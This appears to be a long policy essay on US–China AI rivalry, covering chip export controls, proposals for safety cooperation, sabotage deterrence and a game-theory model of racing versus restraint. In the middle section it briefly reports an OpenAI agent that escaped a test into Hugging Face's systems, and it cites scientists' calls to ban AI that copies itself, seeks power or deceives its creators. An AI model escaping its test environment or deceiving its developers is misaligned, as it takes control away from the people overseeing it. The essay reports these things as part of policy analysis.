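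These objections are strongest against the use Huang was discussing. Werbach thinks both governments want to stop advanced AI from acting in ways its makers did not intend, so their researchers could benefit from talking to each other. He doubts that either government would give up AI that finds unknown software flaws or disrupts an enemy's systems, because soldiers and spies want those abilities. Conversations between scientists could well make accidents less likely without reducing deliberate hacking.

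### Nvidia's interest

Nvidia would profit from winning this argument. In May 2025 Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and said that the H20 ban had forced the company to write off $5.5 billion of inventory and give up $15 billion in sales. Its business there has been much smaller since. 黃 (2026) reported in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！* that licensed chips brought in $2.4 billion from China, about 2.1% of Nvidia's revenue, in the quarter before it stopped shipments in November 2026. Nvidia can prosper without those sales, but it has a lot to gain if the market reopens fully.

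Huang's financial interest is a good reason to check his figures. In the same interview he dismissed estimates that China was short of compute and then said that the United States had 100 times as much as anywhere else. But he could still be right that programmers find it hard to leave CUDA and that Huawei would sell fewer chips if Nvidia came back. Thompson, who doesn't work for Nvidia, agreed with him, while Mowshowitz thinks he is wrong despite owning Nvidia shares.

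Huang was more careful by December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that the world's AI should run on American technology, but that America should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. In the statement, he did not ask for access to the Chinese market. He admitted that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly until recently. Analysts quoted in The Star's *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expected his return to increase bipartisan support for limits on chip sales.

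### What would show that trade or contact works?

Huang tends to combine the claim that trade makes China dependent with the claim that contact makes it more cautious, but either could be true without the other. For example, a company could rely entirely on CUDA and still be reckless.

The H200s that reached China from August 2026 are a small test of whether sales keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. If Huang is right, the companies that received them should have put less effort into moving their software to Huawei's chips, and should now be having more trouble than companies that had already moved. If they used the H200s to get through a shortage while preparing to leave Nvidia, the sales gave China compute and gained Washington very little influence. His larger claim would gain support if buyers in Southeast Asia or the Middle East began choosing Huawei because Chinese models ran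 better on its chips, and not just because the chips were cheaper or easier to get.

The effect of contact is harder to test, because the researchers who attend joint meetings may be the ones who already worry about safety. A friendly conference or a joint statement would therefore be weak evidence. The evidence would be much stronger if a Chinese developer learned of a danger from American colleagues and then delayed a release or withheld a model's weights, even though this put it at a disadvantage, or if an American company did the same after learning from Chinese researchers. To show that selling chips helps, Huang would also need evidence that Chinese researchers talk more freely, or that Beijing lets them, when Nvidia is allowed to sell.

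## The case that cooperation is necessary

Some people think the United States and China will have to cooperate on AI even if they never trust each other. In their view, neither country can make itself safe alone, because a disaster could begin with a model built in either one. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman expects the two to compete fiercely and to cooperate more deeply than ever before, since "they will have no choice."

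Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, and Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, made an early version of this case for MIT Technology Review in January 2025, under the title *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*. They attributed American confidence about winning to an early advantage in chips, which they thought was becoming less decisive. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in 2023, but after a visit to China he argued in the New York Times in April 2026 that they had failed and that the two countries should negotiate over AI safety.

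Mallaby expected the Chinese to care little about safety, but academics and executives kept raising it unprompted. He told The Wire China that he was drawing on eight days and about 30 conversations. His translator warned him that the Communist Party mostly wanted to go faster. The trip is weak evidence of what Beijing would agree to, but most of the case for cooperation doesn't depend on it.

### Dangers that cross borders

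Mallaby thinks American officials concentrated on what China might do with AI and neglected criminals and terrorists. During the Cold War, Washington relied on deterrence to restrain the Soviet government, but it also worked with Moscow to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries and terrorists. Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that fear of reprisals restrains governments but would not stop hackers and terrorists.

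Scientists from both countries share this worry. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) has brought together prominent Chinese and Western researchers since 2023, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. At their fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, they warned that within a year people with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states. They expected AI to make biological attacks easier too, though more slowly, according to the text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

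Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make such misuse hard to stop, because a criminal can strip out the safeguards and run one in private. When hackers used Claude and ChatGPT in a large attack in Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI could cut them off, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done. Mallaby made this point on the CFR podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, in a debate with Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House. McGuire said that the best open-weight models now come from China.

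AI that escapes its developer's control could also do damage abroad. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), describes an OpenAI agent that reportedly got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Xiao sees this as an example of why countries need to cooperate. The incident shows how quickly one company's accident can affect another, but the help came from a model that anyone could download, so it didn't require any agreement between the two governments.

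Xiao makes a better argument about accidents that look like attacks. If an American AI system went wrong and damaged a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might have very little time to work out whether Washington had ordered it, and they could retaliate for an accident. A warning from the American government might prevent that, and would be useful even between enemies.

Both governments clearly want to keep terrorists from using AI to make weapons. It is less certain that they both fear losing control of AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, contributors found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about this the way safety researchers do.

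### China is close behind

Chip controls would remove these dangers only if they kept Chinese developers from building dangerous models at all. In the spring of 2026, Graylin put the best Chinese models two to three months behind the best American ones, Mallaby said six months, and McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, said eight. By any of these estimates, a Chinese company could match a dangerous American model within a year. If it then published the weights, criminals would have the model too.

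McGuire draws the opposite conclusion. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, he argues, slowing Chinese developers is the most important step for anyone who fears those models. He thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. That would give companies and hospitals more time to repair their software, but it would only postpone the danger, because small models keep gaining abilities that only large ones had before. Graylin notes that versions of Alibaba's Qwen that run on an iPhone perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier. McGuire expects this trend to continue and admits that the United States has no good answer to it.

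### Rules at home

American AI companies often argue that regulation would slow them down while China carried on. Graylin replies that China regulates AI more heavily than almost any other country and reviews models before the public can use them. He also notes that the AI companies and investors who talk most about the race would profit from lighter rules. Xiao adds in *Beyond the AI Race* that developers who think they are racing share less about the dangers they find.

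Mallaby compares this with climate policy. For years, American opponents of cutting emissions said there was no point while China kept building coal power stations. China then built huge numbers of solar panels and electric cars, partly to depend less on imported energy. McGuire answered that China still burns more coal every year. Both are right, and the example suggests that Beijing will do much more for the common good when it also gains.

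Astral Codex Ten estimates that cheap safety laws would hardly affect the AI race, so Congress can pass them without an agreement with China. Such an agreement would matter mainly for rules expensive enough to change which country is ahead.

### What the controls cost

Triolo argued in The Cairo Review in 2025 that no worldwide safety rules could work without China's government and companies, and that American policy was driving them away. Washington had blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which made it harder for them to attend international conferences. He also feared that the export controls made war more likely, because Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that chips made there were about to give American companies a permanent advantage.

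Like Huang, Graylin thinks the export controls push China to make its own chips and so will reduce Washington's influence later, though he accepts that they have held Chinese chipmakers back for now.

Xiao worries about a cycle of retaliation. In 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model close to the best American ones, Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they talk. Washington did the opposite with November's remote-access rule.

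Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI while the export controls were in force, so the controls have not prevented talks altogether. But they may make the talks less useful. At the previous round, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the controls lifted (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

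People who favour cooperation disagree about what to do with the chip export controls. Mallaby would not give them up unilaterally but would consider loosening them in exchange for an agreement to stop dangerous models from spreading. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep chips out of the AI talks entirely. The Carnegie commentary supports talks but rejects any deal that trades chips for promises about safety.

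### From warnings to limits

Proposals for cooperation range from a hotline to a ban. They differ most in how far each country would have to rely on the other.

| Proposal | Example | What the other country must do |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions at home | Repairing the software of hospitals and power grids | Nothing |
| Warnings and shared methods | Emergency contacts for AI accidents; comparing safety tests | Give honest information |
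| Keeping dangerous models from third parties | Tests before release; no open weights for the most dangerous models | Control its own companies |
| A joint limit on development | A ban on building AI with certain abilities | Give up a possible advantage and accept checks |

MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings of government experts, who would compare how they test models for help with hacking or with weapons of mass destruction. Each country would take precautions for its own reasons, whatever the other did. They cite the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi said humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments wanted that policy anyway, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. Xiao would add emergency contacts between agencies and a voluntary list of AI-enabled cyber activities that both countries consider unacceptable.

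Mallaby goes further and wants both governments to review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and to keep the most powerful ones from becoming open-weight. He thinks other countries would have to follow because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes requiring all American and Chinese models to pass the same tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. This would give Chinese companies a reason to take part, since MacCarthy expects the United States to ban their models otherwise.

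The IDAIS scientists' London statement was mostly about criminals and terrorists, and each government could carry out much of it alone. At other times the scientists have asked for much more. In Beijing in March 2024 they called for a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators. In Shanghai in July 2025 they called for an international body to help set and verify such limits, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

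Agreement on the modest proposals would not show that the two countries could agree on a limit. Neither government gave up anything it wanted by making the nuclear statement, and McGuire doubts both would willingly forgo any other military use of AI. He also recalls that American and Russian officials quietly cooperated on electronic locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from firing a nuclear weapon. The locks made both countries safer, but neither had to give up any warheads. A limit on AI development would be more like cutting the arsenals, because each country would have to give up something it valued and trust that the other had done the same.

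A limit would also be harder to define. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, told Mallaby that everyone can tell a nuclear weapon from a power station, but the same AI model can do both harmless and dangerous work. The scientists who signed have not solved this problem by signing, and they cannot commit their governments.

The more modest proposals look achievable, but comparing safety tests would not by itself slow any developer down. Someone who mainly fears that people will lose control of AI may think only a joint limit would be enough. The success of an emergency phone line would be very weak evidence that Washington and Beijing would accept such a limit.

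### Who pays for safety?

McGuire agrees that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. He doesn't think this will make Beijing cooperate, because he believes its leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States. Even a government that took the danger seriously might prefer to leave the work of reducing it to its rival. If American companies hold back a dangerous model, China is safer too, and Chinese companies can use the time to catch up. Officials in Washington could reason the same way about Chinese restraint. Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other does, but the comparison leaves out the temptation to let the other country do the work.

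Cooperation would also often burden one country more than the other. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights to win users, while the leading American companies sell access to closed models, so a joint ban on powerful open-weight models would hurt China more. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see American pressure for such a ban as a disguised attempt to hold China back. Mallaby raises the worse possibility that China might restrict a dangerous model at home but allow its export, because the model would mainly disrupt Western networks.

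One answer is to begin with precautions that benefit a country even if its rival does nothing. A hospital that fixes security flaws in its software is safer from attackers, whichever country's model they use. Many of the London scientists' priorities would also help without a rival's cooperation. Governments can test models themselves, give defenders early access to powerful ones and pay for rewriting old programs in safer programming languages.

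Other precautions work less well when only one country takes them. If one government requires companies that make DNA to order to check for dangerous sequences, a terrorist could still order from a country without that rule, so the scientists want governments to coordinate mandatory checks. An American ban on open-weight models might achieve even less if equally dangerous Chinese models remained available. Mallaby sees no point in the United States acting alone on this. McGuire, who expects much less from Beijing, thinks the United States should have its own law anyway.

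China may restrict such models without any agreement. Mallaby thinks it probably will once its companies have models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, because those models would threaten Chinese networks too. MacCarthy wrote in July 2026 that Beijing was already moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. When The Wire China asked Mallaby whether this would make talks unnecessary, he said the two countries would still need common standards and an agreement not to let the harm spread abroad.

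The more a country can protect itself, the less it needs its rival's help. Precautions at home avoid the problem of who bears the burden, but they also weaken the claim that cooperation is necessary. That claim is most convincing for the risk of losing control of AI. If a Chinese company were about to build AI that it could not contain, better-defended American networks might reduce the damage, but they would not stop the company from building it. Unless China held back for its own reasons, preventing that would require a joint limit on development, which is where each government has the most to gain by leaving the sacrifice to the other.

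## The case for negotiating from a lead

Some people who want both countries to limit AI development also want to keep the chip controls, because they think the controls could bring China to agree. Huang would sell the chips now, but they want Washington to keep the controls until there is an agreement to sign, and then lift them as part of it.

### Why the order matters

A government will accept a limit on its own AI only if it expects to do better with the limit than without it. How well it expects to do without one depends a great deal on its compute. If Chinese leaders have far fewer chips than the Americans and think they would lose a race, an agreement that limits both countries protects them from losing. If they had as many chips, they would have a good chance of winning, and the same agreement would look much worse. Selling China the chips before an agreement would therefore remove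 one of its main reasons to sign.

Someone who works on export control policy argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people concerned about AI safety post, that countries disarm under the terms of a treaty and do not hand over their weapons before the negotiations. The commenter also thought the controls had already done most of their diplomatic damage, so lifting the remaining controls would give away the advantage without winning back much trust.

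Alesziegler answered that a deal needs trust as well as leverage. The United States has plenty of leverage over China even without the controls, but the two governments trust each other very little. Relations would be better if Washington lifted the controls than if it kept them, even though Beijing would not forget them. Share prices fell sharply when Trump announced his tariffs in 2025 and partly recovered when he withdrew some of them, although investors knew he could change his mind again. Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 Washington had granted China permanent normal trade relations.

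The Korean example is not very reassuring, since that recovery took nearly 50 years. But alesziegler has a good point about continuing damage. Washington keeps closing gaps that companies find in the controls, as it did with remote access in November 2026. Each new rule gives Beijing another grievance, so some of the diplomatic damage is still to come.

A little evidence suggests that a lead helps to get talks started. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC in 2026 that he did not think the two governments would be having "the same discussions if they were this far ahead of us." Domino Theory, which reported the remark, noted that he did not say how much of the lead he attributed to export controls. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese diplomats mainly wanted the controls lifted, which suggests that Beijing would concede something in return, though it is much less clear that it would accept a limit on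 its own AI.

The leverage probably won't last. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that the controls have slowed China's progress but argues that they only delay China catching up. Once Chinese factories can make enough good chips, an American offer to lift the controls will be worth little. Chinese leaders who expect to reach that point soon may prefer to wait. Washington would have to make its offer while China is short of chips and expects to stay short for years.

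### Chips for safety

In the simplest bargain, the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger AI safety measures. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) calls this "chips for safety" and argues that Washington should reject it, as it did in 2024. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, also considers a grand bargain to relax the whole AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. He doesn't explain his objections to chips for safety in detail, but the deal has several obvious problems.

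The most serious problem with trading chips for safety promises is that only China could take back what it gave. An AI chip works for years, and the United States can't recall it from a Chinese data centre. China could drop a promise to test its models, or to keep dangerous ones private, at any time. If it did so a year after the chips arrived, it would be better equipped to race than before the agreement. Even while China kept its promise, the extra compute would help its developers build more powerful models, which would make the safety measures more necessary and perhaps less adequate.

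Washington might also give up chips in exchange for safety measures that China would have taken anyway. Singer mentions that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found similar to his company's. If Beijing wants such tests for its own protection, it doesn't need chips as a reward. The offer could even give it a reason to delay safety measures until it got chips in return.

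Chinese officials have reason to doubt American promises too. The US government reversed its policy on the H20 chip twice, and it could stop deliveries after China had changed its laws. MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid this problem by keeping export controls out of the AI talks.

Smaller steps would make the exchange safer. The United States could send a limited number of chips each time China did something that outsiders could verify. Or it could let Chinese companies rent compute abroad. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, can cut off a customer in minutes, although it can't take back a model the customer has already trained. Current US rules do almost the opposite, because the January 2026 rule allows sales of chips that Washington can never recall, while the November rule restricts rented access, which could be withdrawn at any time.

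The Trump administration has already traded away some of the controls, but for money. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that this turned the controls into "something like a bargaining chip", and Bessent suggested extending the arrangement to other industries. When Trump allowed sales of the H200 that December, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the United States was getting little in return for chips that China did not want. It blamed Washington's fear of disrupting trade.

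Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice between more deals of this kind and strict enforcement, and predicts something in between. If the aim is to trade the controls for a safety agreement, the deals waste them. Strict enforcement would preserve them, but that helps only if an American government eventually offers China that trade.

### Holding back at home

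A mutual limit also requires the United States to slow down, and in 2026 some people inside the AI companies began to prepare for that. On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI supported the employees in a company statement that put the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

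By mid-September nearly 1,400 people had signed. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) explain that companies need tools to show one another that they are keeping their promises, but that researchers don't yet know what is technically possible. The same tools would matter in a bargain with China, because without them Washington could not tell whether it was getting anything for its chips, and Beijing could not tell whether American companies had slowed down.

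Amodei borrowed the employees' phrase for his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps that could overlap. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of AI progress. The last step was coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

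The essay also repeated his call for stricter limits on China, which he expected to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Global Times quoted the passage in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

This plan is close to negotiating from a lead, but anyone who wants to use the controls as leverage has to be willing to give them up for the right agreement. In November Amodei still wanted to pursue coordination "while also holding the line on export controls". He had written in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead, so on his terms China would be agreeing to slow down and stay behind.

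Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think Beijing would never sign such an agreement. They argue that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, and should use that threat to get a deal that binds both countries and doesn't leave China permanently in second place. Alesziegler likewise expects either a continuing race or the same limit on both countries. If they are right, the United States can use its lead to bring China to an agreement, but would have to give up that lead as part of it.

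In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and Chinese leaders seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, he would have American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing, while Washington tried to slow China down.

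A pause would convince Beijing far more than an essay could, because American companies would have to give something up. It would also use up part of the lead before China had promised anything, which advocates of bargaining from a lead warn against. The loss from a pause of a few months might be tolerable if the existing chip controls stayed in force, but a pause of several years would give the lead away.

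### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on a different kind of pressure. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data. They argue that if one country tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would have good reason to wreck the project before it was finished. A rival could start by spying, move on to cyberattacks that secretly spoil a training run, and eventually bomb the data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and hope that fear of it would stop either country from rushing ahead.

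Chip controls make racing less attractive only to the country that is behind. The threat of sabotage could also restrain the leader, because China could damage an American data centre without having better AI than the United States. That threat might give Washington a reason to accept a limit it would otherwise consider unnecessary.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects is a dangerous way to restrain it. Governments can't easily see how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. An attack might also fail, because a developer could spread its training over many sites and keep copies of its models elsewhere. The victim might mistake a secret attack for a software fault and learn nothing from it, or treat an open attack as an act of war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate,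 and to build data centres far from cities. Those measures would reduce the danger, but if two governments could agree on them, they might do better to agree on a limit to AI development.

### The same limit for both

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted an agreement of that kind, which Lifland suggests as one model. The United States and China would lead a group of countries that capped the compute used to train any one model and banned research that would let developers get round the cap. Inspectors would track the chips. The researchers admit that the world would lose some useful AI, that inspections might leak secrets, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They don't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement soon, so they also set out stages leading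 up to it.

Stages help because neither country has to give up everything while waiting to see whether the other will. They would also give Washington a natural time to lift the chip controls, since it would have less reason to withhold chips that inspectors could monitor. Trading chips for safety would still carry some risk, because Beijing would keep the chips if it later expelled the inspectors. The United States would have to limit how many it sent, or have enough warning to start racing again before China could do much with them.

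### Would the leader stop?

A large lead might make Chinese leaders want an agreement, but it would also make American leaders want one less. If American leaders expect to win, agreeing to limit both countries would mean giving up the victory. They would accept a limit only if they feared something worse than losing the lead, such as AI that nobody could control. Chip export controls don't create that fear, and a comfortable lead may weaken it.

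American leaders have shown little sign of wanting such a bargain. In a September 2026 conversation with Singer, Anton Leicht said that Trump had indicated no interest in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. He added that even if most companies agreed to slow down, the risk would be almost as great if one major developer refused.

The companies have done little on their own. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Amodei has also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland and his colleagues calculate that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland thinks the wait would be useful but should be longer.

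Alesziegler objects that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed export controls to get a pause in AI development. A later president who became frightened of AI after a serious accident could still offer to ease them in exchange for one. But people who defend the controls as leverage are relying on a future government to want a pause, which this one does not. In the meantime, the controls mainly serve to keep the US ahead.

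### How the controls look from Beijing

Pressure leads a government to negotiate only if it believes an agreement would end the pressure. November's remote-access rule was openly meant to hold Chinese developers back, and officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington would want to do so no matter how safe Chinese models were.

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer. The commerce ministry's complaint about American "technological hegemony", which Stan presented as an answer to Amodei's essay, seems to have come a few days before it, in a dispute over distillation, judging by the Global Times report. In a Straits Times letter, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser complained that Amodei could hardly expect China to negotiate after calling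 it authoritarian and a grave danger. The letter cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. Leaders may be less sensitive to such language than the public, and governments often negotiate with people who insult them, so Amodei's terms probably matter more than how he describes China.

Some Chinese engineers see the American lead itself as the danger. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a September 2026 blog post that he was helping to build AI that would soon do his own job, because other companies would build it anyway. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI widely, and he especially didn't want Anthropic to control it (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). One engineer's post is no guide to what Xi thinks, but it went viral in China, and it shows how a lead that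 Amodei defends as a safety measure can give a Chinese researcher a reason to work faster.

Singer thinks China may drop its refusal to slow down as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Before the two governments met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a research group close to the Democrats, urged them to share their worries about losing control of AI and to start discussing the speed of its development, without expecting a treaty. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst dangers was possible.

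Washington could test Beijing's interest more directly by announcing which controls it would lift, in what order, and what China would have to do first. NATO did something similar in 1979, when it decided to put new missiles in Western Europe and offered to negotiate limits on them at the same time. The United States would give up no compute by making such an offer, since no chips would ship until China had accepted, and Beijing would find it harder to argue that the controls exist only to hold China back. But senators who want the door to China "slammed shut" would have to let a president promise to lift controls, and Chinese officials would know that the next president could break the promise.

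## Why rivals race and when they can stop

Two governments can both prefer to slow down and still race, because each has to choose without knowing what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show when restraint would make sense and how far each government would have to trust the other or be able to catch it cheating, though it can't show what Washington or Beijing wants.

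### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and security dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon recount in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In it, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep quiet than if both talk. If AI development is like this, each country wants to race even when it is certain its rival has stopped. A treaty that relied on promises alone would then fail, since each country would gain by breaking it.

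The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their places, while any one of them can catch a rabbit alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a rabbit, so a hunter who trusts the others to stay has no reason to leave, but one who expects them to wander off should go after a rabbit too. It is stable for all of them to hunt the stag or for all of them to hunt rabbits, since no hunter gains by being the only one to change. Which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. Some writers call this a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

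In a 1978 article on the security dilemma, the American political scientist Robert Jervis examined how that trust breaks down. A government that arms to protect itself also makes its rivals feel less safe, so they arm in turn. Abraham and colleagues note that the problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. This is difficult with AI because the same model can serve both purposes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles. Each government may therefore misjudge who is ahead.

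People who want to keep China behind usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner thinks a government could win outright by secretly breaking an AI treaty, so both governments would be tempted to break it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes a blunter version of this view: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." People who consider cooperation necessary mostly assume a stag hunt, as Graylin does explicitly. Those who would bargain from a lead think China currently prefers to race, and they hope to change that preference with chips. Huang's case for selling chips is about market share and doesn't depend on either game. But he also hopes that researchers can agree on what not to use AI for, and such an agreement would last only if both countries preferred to keep it.

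Babic and Wong (2026), who teach at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that AI is a stag hunt. They say a race needs a prize that only one runner can have, whereas one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it. For example, anyone can run DeepSeek's models. Their "stag", the reward for cooperating, is partly avoiding mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating, and partly the commercial benefits of AI for the public in both countries.

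This argument is convincing for trade and for preventing accidents. But a situation is a stag hunt only if each player ranks the outcomes in a certain order, and two countries can share a model without ranking them that way. Both can run DeepSeek's software, but only one can have the stronger armed forces. Aschenbrenner could accept everything Babic and Wong write about commerce and still expect a military race.

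*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has the opposite weakness. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and concludes that each country will cut safety work to the minimum. The formula leaves out the harm from losing control of AI, so the race follows almost directly from how the paper defines security.

### A worked example

Suppose that each country either restrains its AI development or races, with the following payoffs.

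| What the two countries do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one races | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |

The two games differ only in the payoff for racing alone. In the stag hunt it is 3, less than the 4 from joint restraint, perhaps because hastily built AI would endanger the winner too. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 5, because winning is worth more than joint restraint.

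Now suppose the countries have agreed to restrain. Let p be the chance that the rival means to keep the agreement, and let d be the chance that a country catches the other's breach in time to match it. Matching the breach turns it into an ordinary race, which leaves both with 2.

A country that restrains gets 4 if its rival does too. If the rival cheats, it gets 2 when it catches the breach and 0 when it doesn't. On average it gets

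4p + 2d(1 − p).

A country that races gets 2 if its rival is also racing. If the rival restrains, the racer gets 2 when the rival catches it and the payoff for racing alone when the rival doesn't. In the stag hunt, that averages

p[2d + 3(1 − d)] + 2(1 − p).

Restraint pays when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Moving the terms with p to the left and those with (1 − p) to the right gives

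p(1 + d) ≥ 2(1 − p)(1 − d).

The left side is what a country gains by restraining if its rival is honest, and the right side is what it loses if its rival cheats, each multiplied by the chance of that happening. For the prisoner's dilemma, putting 5 in place of 3 changes the condition to

p(3d − 1) ≥ 2(1 − p)(1 − d).

Solving for p shows how confident a country must be in its rival before restraint pays.

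| Chance of catching a breach in time (d) | p needed in the stag hunt | p needed in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | Restraint never pays |
| 1/2 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | 2/9 | 2/7 |

In the stag hunt, a country that can't detect cheating must be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will keep an agreement before it makes sense to keep it too. With better detection, it needs much less trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone isn't enough, because a country certain that its rival will keep the agreement still gets 5 by breaking it and only 4 by keeping it. Restraint can be the better choice only if the chance of catching a breach is more than one in three. If that chance is three in four, however, a country needs nearly the same amount of trust in both games. People who disagree about which game the United States and China are playing could therefore still agree that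 detection is valuable.

The payoffs are invented, and other numbers would move the thresholds. The example assumes that the two countries are alike, know each other's payoffs and have only two choices. It leaves out third countries and the companies that develop AI. It treats p and d as separate, although better detection would also give the rival more reason to show restraint. It also ignores false alarms. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest country half the time, and each accusation restarted the race, joint restraint would be worth 3 on average instead of 4.

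Another simplification is that each country chooses only once. If they choose repeatedly, each can punish a breach by racing from then on. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that cheats gets 5 in that round and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. If both countries see every breach as soon as the round ends, each does at least as well by keeping the agreement as by cheating, provided each round has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another.

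The AI race may not last many rounds. Abraham and colleagues point out that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end the game, and a threat of later punishment does little to deter a country that expects to have won by then. In their repeated model, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, which is a good reason to negotiate early. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) suggests that repeatedly renewing an agreement could also help, because each country would have future benefits to protect.

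### What makes it one game or the other

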